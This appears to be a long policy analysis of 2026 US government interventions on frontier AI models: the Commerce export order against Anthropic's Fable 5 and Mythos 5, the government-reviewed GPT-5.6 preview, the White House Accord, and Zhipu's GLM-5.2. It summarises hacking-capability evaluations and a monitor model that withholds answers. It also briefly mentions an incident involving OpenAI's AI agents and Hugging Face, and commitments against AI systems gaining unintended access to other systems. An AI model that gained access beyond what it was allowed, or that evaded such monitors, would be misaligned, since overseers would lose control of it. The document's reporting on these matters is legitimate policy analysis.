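Rozenshtein also offers the government the argument that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. If Fable 5 wrote instructions that someone needed to build a controlled hacking tool, those instructions could meet the legal definition of technology whether a person or a machine wrote them. This argument is probably the best legal basis for officials' concern about Mythos. In the dispute over Amazon's finding, Anthropic says the answers contained only flaws that were already public. If so, they would be poor candidates for control, because the regulations exclude published information.

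However, an argument about some answers cannot easily justify a ban on all of them. Most people who used Fable 5 were not asking about cyberweapons. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers, and that answers that do not yet exist amount at most to potential access to technology.

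### Whether remote use is an export

If a cloud company copied a model's weights from Virginia to a data centre in Frankfurt, that would clearly be an export, since the regulations cover any transmission of an item out of the United States. It is harder to say whether there is an export when a customer in Berlin only sends prompts to the model.

BIS had answered related questions in three advisory opinions, which companies have relied on since. The first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) covered cloud computing, where customers store data or run programs on the provider's machines. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

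In the 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT workers who had access to customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to describing an AI service. The customers used complete applications on an American server without downloading them, and BIS concluded that no software had been exported. It took the same view of certain restricted encryption software, even when the users were foreign governments. BIS wrote that without an export, there was no basis for requiring a licence. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer who uses Fable 5.

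Commerce can reply that BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts it had received, which were different from Anthropic's. The cloud provider supplied only computing capacity and could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the capability itself and uses classifiers to check requests. In 2014 BIS conceded that there "may be export of technology" when a server returns its results to a foreign user. Combined with Rozenshtein's argument about answers, that concession is quite helpful to the government. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* counts written exchanges of technology with a foreign person as a release, and a chat with a model could be such an exchange if the answer contained controlled technology.

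To control all use of a model, though, Commerce would have to show that using the model releases the technology inside it. Under the rule, a release requires an inspection that reveals technology or source code, and Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not one, according to Harvard Law Review.

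The Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to respond by citing distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. So a user can learn something valuable about a model from its answers alone. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of effort, and BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports. Distillation would also be a better reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts than to forbid anyone abroad from asking even one question.

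The government could have used a rule that doesn't require an export. BIS noted in 2009 that section 744.6 restricts services that Americans knowingly provide to certain foreign weapons programmes, even if the services involve no item under the regulations. The 2018 Act extended this kind of control to foreign military intelligence services, and BIS implemented the change in its *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021). Selling a Chinese military-intelligence unit access to Mythos 5 fits such a rule much better than it fits the definition of an export. Lutnick relied on section 744.22 instead. A rule against knowingly helping foreign military intelligence would not have given him a basis for cutting off Canadian programmers either.

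### Countries of concern and a worldwide ban

The order covered people in every country, but section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries. This mismatch would exist even if remote use were an export. Harvard Law Review called the choice of section odd, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it this way.

The text is more favourable to the government than these comments suggest. BIS must find a risk that an item will be diverted to a listed country's military-intelligence agency, "wherever located", but the export itself need not go to one of those countries. Commerce could therefore require a licence for a shipment to Germany if it thought the German buyer might pass the goods to the GRU. A foreign agent could also open a Claude account in another country under a false name, and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably check nationality. Harvard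 Law Review objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served, but this matters less than it might seem, because BIS only has to find a risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user.

Mayer Brown also thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce's finding of risk some factual basis. The order's weak point is that the section lets BIS require licences for "specific" exports, while the order covers all exports to all foreigners. If the possibility of a false name were enough to justify an order, Commerce could use the section to require a licence worldwide for almost any online product.

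Lutnick's next letter made the original order look broader than necessary. According to Axios, when he let Mythos 5 return to listed organisations on June 26, he wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Officials had needed two weeks to distinguish some low-risk users from the rest, and they could fairly say they didn't have that long on June 12. The lack of time might excuse a broad order for a few days, but it doesn't explain how the section authorised one.

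### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would give Commerce clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access, including a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, according to CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres they do not own. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the Anthropic order on June 30.

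Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as evidence that current law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. This inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle an unclear point of law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The three BIS opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency understood its own rules. Congress did not overturn that understanding when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, four years after the last opinion.

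If the bill became law, it would settle most of the argument about whether remote use is an export, but the government would still have to justify a worldwide ban.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took these questions to federal court in Washington on June 23, when it sued the government in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic is not a party to the case.

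Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors would get ahead while it lacked the model. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

Its main claim is that the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act. According to Harvard Law Review, it also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". That term comes from the Berman Amendment, which stops presidents from using emergency economic powers to block publications, films and similar material. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. But in section 4817, Congress barred the Commerce Secretary from controlling technology that the amendment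 protects. Legion can therefore use the argument against Lutnick's power under section 4817, but it would not defeat his other power, under section 744.22. A court might well doubt that an AI service resembles a film or a newspaper.

The government also has a defence that doesn't depend on how the law defines an export. Congress exempted most actions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that Lutnick acted outside his powers altogether or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that he reasoned badly.

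The government had not responded when The Next Web reported the suit on June 24. Six days later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which restored Legion's access to the model and left the court no order to suspend. Federal courts usually dismiss such a case as moot. They can make an exception if the defendant stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, and Legion has a fair argument for one. Lutnick never conceded that remote access was outside his powers. His June 26 letter referred to exports and "deemed exports", and he could send another is-informed letter at any time. The government could reply that it withdrew the order because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, so a repeat is unlikely. If the court accepts that, the law will remain unsettled for the next company that receives such a letter.

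### Why published weights are harder to control

Commerce has much less power over a model whose weights are already public. The export regulations do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists posting on a public internet site as one way to publish. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 easily fits the definition. Lutnick could not have used section 744.22(b) against those weights, because it covers only items that are subject to the regulations.

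The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion, because Fable 5 was widely available. This seems doubtful, because the exclusion covers subscriptions open to anyone only for information that subscribers obtain and may pass on. Anthropic's subscribers received answers but not the model itself.

The exclusion matters even for a Chinese model, because the regulations cover every item in the United States, wherever it was made. Without the exclusion, an American company that hosted GLM-5.2 for customers abroad might have to worry about receiving a letter like Anthropic's. Businesses therefore had both a legal and a practical reason to think that an open-weight model was less likely to be cut off suddenly.

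Commerce wrote this exclusion and can change it. It has already made exceptions for some published encryption software and for computer files that tell a machine how to make a gun, so it could try to add one for the weights of powerful models. The exclusion also doesn't protect an American developer's weights until they are published. Before then they are an ordinary item under the regulations, and BIS could send a letter the day before the release. Z.ai is safer because it trains and publishes its models in China. Washington would have to restrict what Americans may import, host or use, which export law was not designed to do.

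The Biden-era diffusion rule exempted published weights. It covered closed models only if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it exempted those less capable than the best open model. Commerce saw little point in licensing a model when foreigners could download an equal or better one for free. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones. Lutnick's letter had no exemption for closed models that were less capable than open ones. The House members asked him whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capabilities as Fable 5.

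### The encryption cases

The United States has tried to control published code before. In the 1990s the government required licences to export strong encryption software and treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Two academics argued that these rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The judges held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. They objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline and no prompt review by a judge. But the full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its encryption rules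 in early 2000, before the rehearing could settle the matter.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling still stands, but the court also said the government may regulate what code does if it has an important interest and isn't trying to suppress ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court. BIS's scope rules still exempt printed encryption code and cover the electronic version, with some exceptions for publicly available code.

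The cases would help someone who wanted to publish a model's weights, but how much is uncertain. Unlike source code, which people write and read, weights come from a training process, and nobody can read 753 billion numbers as an explanation of anything. Weights resemble object code in this respect, and the judges in Bernstein's case avoided deciding whether object code was speech. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, which is a kind of scientific communication.

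The stronger part of the argument for publishers is procedural. An is-informed letter that stopped a developer from releasing weights would require the developer to get an official's permission before publishing, with a presumption of denial. The 1999 panel objected to a very similar arrangement. Z.ai could not make this argument, since foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but an American who wanted to host or republish its weights could.

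## The government-approved preview of GPT-5.6

The arguments over export law had little bearing on OpenAI's case, because officials asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6 rather than ordering it to. Two White House offices, one headed by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the other responsible for science and technology policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff about the request on Wednesday, June 24, and the limited preview began that Friday.

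### The three models and the list of customers

OpenAI previewed three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra performs about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna is the cheapest, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. About 20 companies could use them through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026) also mentions access through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. ChatGPT users had to wait. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not name the companies, which could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

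Sources disagree about what officials did with the list of names. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But in a memo to staff the day before, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns*. Stan (2026) likewise wrote in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the government had approved each name individually. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI also described a process in which it shares names and the government gives feedback.

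Published first-hand statements confirm only that OpenAI shared the names with the government. The evidence for approval is mostly the memo, known from press reports. But Altman was in a position to know, and OpenAI's milder term, "feedback," is compatible with approval if the company never gave access to anyone officials objected to. The reports don't cite a government document approving the names, whereas Lutnick attached the list for Mythos 5 to a signed letter. They also don't mention any customer that officials turned down. "Government-approved" is probably a fair description of how the preview worked, but it was not a formal legal status.

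### What worried officials

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests give this some support. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and awards credit for each step towards a working attack. Sol scored 73.5%, while Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April, scored 74.2%. Sol used about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI did not include the newer Mythos 5 in this comparison, and Roytburg and Nolan thought Sol was slightly behind that model.

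Two outside groups also tested Sol, and OpenAI published their results on July 9 in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Sol could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and it already had a way in. The institute cautioned that its simulations were much simpler than real networks.

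Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found less of a difference. It asked Sol to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, while GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. One flaw Sol found would let people with read-only access to a widely used database change or delete its contents. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, and Irregular rated the two models' offensive abilities as roughly equal, with Sol perhaps slightly ahead.

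OpenAI rated all three models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. To check for these abilities, OpenAI had Sol work for days on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of exploits but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue.

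This finding has limited bearing on the dispute, because OpenAI defines the threshold and runs most of the tests, and a model below the threshold can still help attackers a great deal. OpenAI also wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and it gave that uncertainty as a reason for the phased release, in addition to the government's request.

The restriction is harder to justify for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna. On OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, Luna did worse than GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available. On ExploitGym, a test of building working exploits from known flaws, Terra scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and Luna about the same as the older GPT-5.4. If officials were worried about Mythos-like abilities, they had a reason to hold back Sol. They may have wanted to test the whole family before allowing any of it to be released, but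 nobody has publicly explained why Luna was held back.

### The case for reviewing models before release

According to Axios' source, the administration argued that models had become so powerful that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards. The formal testing process under Trump's June 2 order did not exist yet, so officials improvised a substitute.

Reviewing a model before its release also avoids much of the damage that the Fable 5 shutdown had caused two weeks earlier. Nobody loses a product they already use, and testers get more than the single day that officials had to consider Amazon's warning. CAISI had already signed agreements on May 5 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The June preview was new in that officials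 had a say in who could be a customer while the tests continued.

OpenAI complied but wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the restrictions kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The point about defenders is the most persuasive. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access gives people a chance to repair their systems before attackers get stronger tools. Twenty companies could start on this in June, but a hospital or a small software firm could not. The argument depends on the safeguards stopping most attackers, which CAISI was supposed to be checking.

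Other critics objected to the lack of rules. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, said the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime for AI since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Officials had published no criteria for joining the preview and no way to appeal, so a company left off the list could not have shown that the decision was unfair. This criticism applies even if the testing was worthwhile.

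### From the preview to general release

CAISI continued testing after June 26, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models on Thursday. It also said it was immediately expanding preview access globally, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

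A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman told CNBC that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman did not say what the changes were. He said government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go more smoothly.

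The review was fairly quick, but outsiders cannot understand it or judge whether it was fair. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. But the company had already described the main safeguards on June 26, including a larger model that reviews suspicious conversations and can withhold an answer. Without a list of the later changes, outsiders cannot tell how much the extra two weeks improved the models' security.

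### How the request differed from the Anthropic order

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Licence requirement from the Commerce Department, with a threat of civil and criminal penalties | Request from two White House offices, with no published legal order |
| Timing | Three days after Fable 5's public release | Before any release |
| Who was excluded | All foreign nationals under the order, and in practice all users | Everyone except about 20 companies, Americans included |
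| Length of delay | Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days, and Mythos 5 for 14 days even for the first organisations to get it back | 13 days between the preview and general release |

The delays were similar in length, but only Anthropic's customers lost a model they had started to use. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5 and could not have built anything on GPT-5.6 yet, so they only had to wait. A 13-day wait for a new model is, on its own, a weak reason to move a business to open-weight software.

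The request may have mattered more for its effect on what businesses expected. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) noted that the government was no longer singling out Anthropic. Buyers now had some reason to think that any American company's strongest closed model could be delayed or become unavailable.

### How voluntary the preview was

OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and no law appears to have compelled it. But Techopedia reported that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Axios' source gave a milder account of their June 24 conversation, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Both accounts seem inconsistent with the White House official's statement that nobody needed permission.

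Lutnick had sent Anthropic his letter only 12 days before that conversation. The legal basis for a similar letter to OpenAI would have been doubtful, but OpenAI could have lost weeks of sales before a court ruled on it. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. This suggests he expected a refusal to cause a longer delay.

Fear of the same treatment explains only part of OpenAI's cooperation. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, starting before Anthropic's shutdown. According to Axios, it knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model until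 the White House asked. OpenAI would probably have let the government test GPT-5.6 anyway. It was legally free to refuse the customer list, but it probably accepted because it had just seen, from Anthropic's shutdown, what could happen to a company that argued.

### The promised process and the White House Accord

When it announced the preview, OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". A first version followed on August 4, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. In an article on the complaints of smaller AI developers, Nolan (2026) reported that the administration had decided not to publish the framework. Critics feared that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

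ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a September 9 letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked Trump to release the text and urged his administration to develop the framework transparently. The secrecy weakens the framework even if its contents are sensible. The large developers at the meeting may now have the repeatable process that OpenAI wanted, but their customers still can't tell how long a review might take or what could cause a model to fail.

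On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), they also agreed to protect against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

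Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the Accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Officials had spent June deciding who could use particular models, but the Accord deals mainly with how the companies supervise themselves, so customers can learn little from it about whether the next model will arrive on time.

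Progress after that was slow. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House's new AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, for four of the Accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

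By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. A roadmap for technical safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is due by the same date, according to the Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

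Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as businesses do for their financial accounts, but financial auditors work under laws and professional standards that have no settled equivalent for AI safety. The value of the AI audits will depend a lot on how much access the auditors get and whether they can publish what they find.

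### The delay of Astra

OpenAI itself delayed at least one later model for security reasons. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It slowed work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. Neither account indicates that the government asked for the delay.

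OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after a security incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. OpenAI says it used the pause to better isolate its training systems and monitor them more closely. By September 1, Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That day, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

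This restriction was narrower than the one in June, even though OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous. In June almost everyone had to wait for all three GPT-5.6 models, whereas OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public and withhold only its most dangerous abilities. That would give ordinary customers less reason to look for an alternative, provided the safeguards separating public from restricted access work.

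## GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model released during the shutdown

On June 13 the Beijing company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service. This gave customers a new alternative to American closed models within a day of losing Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who said the rise in Zhipu's shares showed that "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created". Investors were also responding to the strength of the new model.

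### Z.ai and the US trade blacklist

Researchers at Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, saying its research helped to modernise China's military. Anyone, including Nvidia, now needs a licence to send Zhipu items covered by US export rules, such as advanced American chips for training new models. The listing doesn't stop Americans from using what Zhipu publishes, so US companies can still download GLM-5.2.

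The blacklist is one reason the press took such an interest in Zhipu's chips. The headline of James (2026), *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, described GLM-5.2 as "powered by Huawei silicon". According to a report by 凤凰网科技, *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu had adapted its online service by release day to Huawei's Ascend chips and seven other Chinese product lines, including those of Cambricon and Moore Threads.

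That claim concerns inference, the work of running a finished model to answer requests. Training takes far more computing power, and a model trained on other chips can still run on Huawei's. The report supports the view that Zhipu can serve customers without American chips, but it isn't evidence that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 without them. People who download the model don't need Chinese hardware. The model card for a compressed version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists compatible Dell servers with Nvidia or AMD chips.

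### How GLM-5.2 works

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them to produce each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the network contains many separate blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a 40-billion-parameter model. The computer still has to hold all 753 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

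GLM-5.2 can take in one million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, could take in 200,000 tokens, according to Willison. The extra room matters most for agents, models that work through a long task by running commands and reading the results. An agent that runs out of room has to summarise or discard its earlier work.

The Chinese AI outlet 新智元 tested GLM-5.2's long context by giving it a month of server logs and asking it to explain a crash on May 28 (*Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放*, 2026). The model traced the crash to a May 3 warning that had looked harmless at the time and sat among thousands of normal entries. The test shows how a long context can be useful, but it is a single success chosen by an enthusiastic reviewer.

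Long contexts require a lot of computation because a language model compares each token it writes with the tokens before it. GLM-5.2 reduces this work with sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. At a million tokens, even the scoring requires a lot of computation, since layer after layer repeats it. Zhipu's new technique, IndexShare, runs the indexer once for every four of these layers and reuses its selection. According to the model card, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens. The reduction should be much smaller for short texts, where the indexer has few tokens to score.

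Zhipu also improved a component that predicts several tokens ahead. The full model checks these predictions together and keeps the run of correct ones, which is faster than generating each token separately. Zhipu reports that these runs are now up to 20% longer.

GLM-5.2 reads only text. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) reports that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent the model an image, the session stopped working until he cleared the context by hand. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the programmer Jeremy Howard called the model "at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5" for his own work but named the lack of vision as its major gap.

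The model card presents the MIT licence as offering "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Zhipu has not disclosed the training data or the training methods specific to this version, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2 is therefore open-weight, not open-source in the strict sense.

### Whether the order prompted the release

At 2:30 p.m. Beijing time on Saturday, June 13, 每日经济新闻's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported Zhipu's announcement that it would open GLM-5.2 to all GLM Coding Plan subscribers at 5:21 that evening and release the API and weights the following week. Zhipu kept to this schedule, and NVIDIA's software catalogue lists June 16 as the weights' release date.

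Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, which was 5:21 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to the public exactly 12 hours later, at 5:21 p.m. Beijing time. The timing may have been a joke at Washington's expense, but 521 is also Chinese internet slang for "I love you", and its first two digits match the model's version number, 5.2.

GLM-5.2 existed before the letter, whatever the reason for the timing of its release. 新智元 wrote on June 13 that Zhipu had opened a test to some subscribers "前两天" (a couple of days earlier), which suggests about June 11. The phrase is loose, but even a test that began on June 12 in Beijing would have come before the letter. This is only one outlet's recollection, but the model is too large for work on it to have started after the letter.

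The order could still have influenced the date. Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, noted that companies rarely release a model on a Saturday without some odd reason. He thought Zhipu wanted to take advantage of the mood against Anthropic, but he linked that mood to Fable 5's hidden safeguards rather than to the order. The safeguards affected AI researchers, many of whom saw Anthropic as hostile to open science. If Lambert was right, Zhipu might have hurried even without the order.

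Zhipu used the shutdown in its marketing. Shen reported that its founder, Tang Jie, called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" on X while advertising how open his own model was. In its launch slogan, the company argued that frontier AI should not belong to a few people or be subject to recall under a few people's rules.

Zhipu charged the same API price for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1, according to the *GLM-5.2* page of the research firm SemiAnalysis, rather than cutting it to win over stranded Claude users. It may not have needed a price cut, because it was already struggling to keep up with demand four months before anyone lost access to Fable 5. Headlines from 每日经济新闻 show that Zhipu temporarily limited sales of its coding plan in January. In February, they show, it announced a price rise and looked for "computing partners" because of surging global demand for GLM-5.

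### What the benchmarks measure

Zhipu's case for GLM-5.2 rests mainly on three tests on long programming tasks. Outside groups ran all three, so the results are more credible than scores Zhipu produced itself.

- FrontierSWE gives an agent open-ended technical projects that take hours or tens of hours, such as speeding up a system, building a large program or doing applied research in machine learning. The company Proximal ran the test.
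- PostTrainBench gives an agent one Nvidia H100, a graphics card for data centres, and measures how much the agent can improve small AI models by training them further. The benchmark's own team ran it.
- SWE-Marathon has the longest tasks, including writing a compiler, the kind of program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Abundant AI ran it.

The model card also gives scores for several other coding tests, most of which Zhipu itself ran on GLM-5.2. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. SWE-bench Pro requires changes to existing software projects, and NL2Repo requires building an entire project from a written description. In DeepSWE, the agent has two hours to solve a software task in an isolated environment without internet access.

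| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 58.0 | 70.0 |

Zhipu wrote in its release post, *GLM-5.2*, that the model trailed Opus 4.8 by 1% on FrontierSWE. The Decoder, a German technology site, also reported the score as a percentage. The model card calls it a "dominance" score and dates it to June 16, which suggests that it ranks models against each other and changes as new ones are added. If so, the small gap means that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 against the same competition, not that the two models finished nearly the same share of the projects.

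Zhipu chose its most flattering comparison for the headline. Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 7 points on SWE-bench Pro, 12 on DeepSWE and 21 on NL2Repo, and scores twice as high on SWE-Marathon. GLM-5.2 is closer to GPT-5.5, which it beats on four of the seven tests but trails by a wide margin on DeepSWE. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says GLM-5.2 ranks first on PostTrainBench, but it ranks second in the model card's figures.

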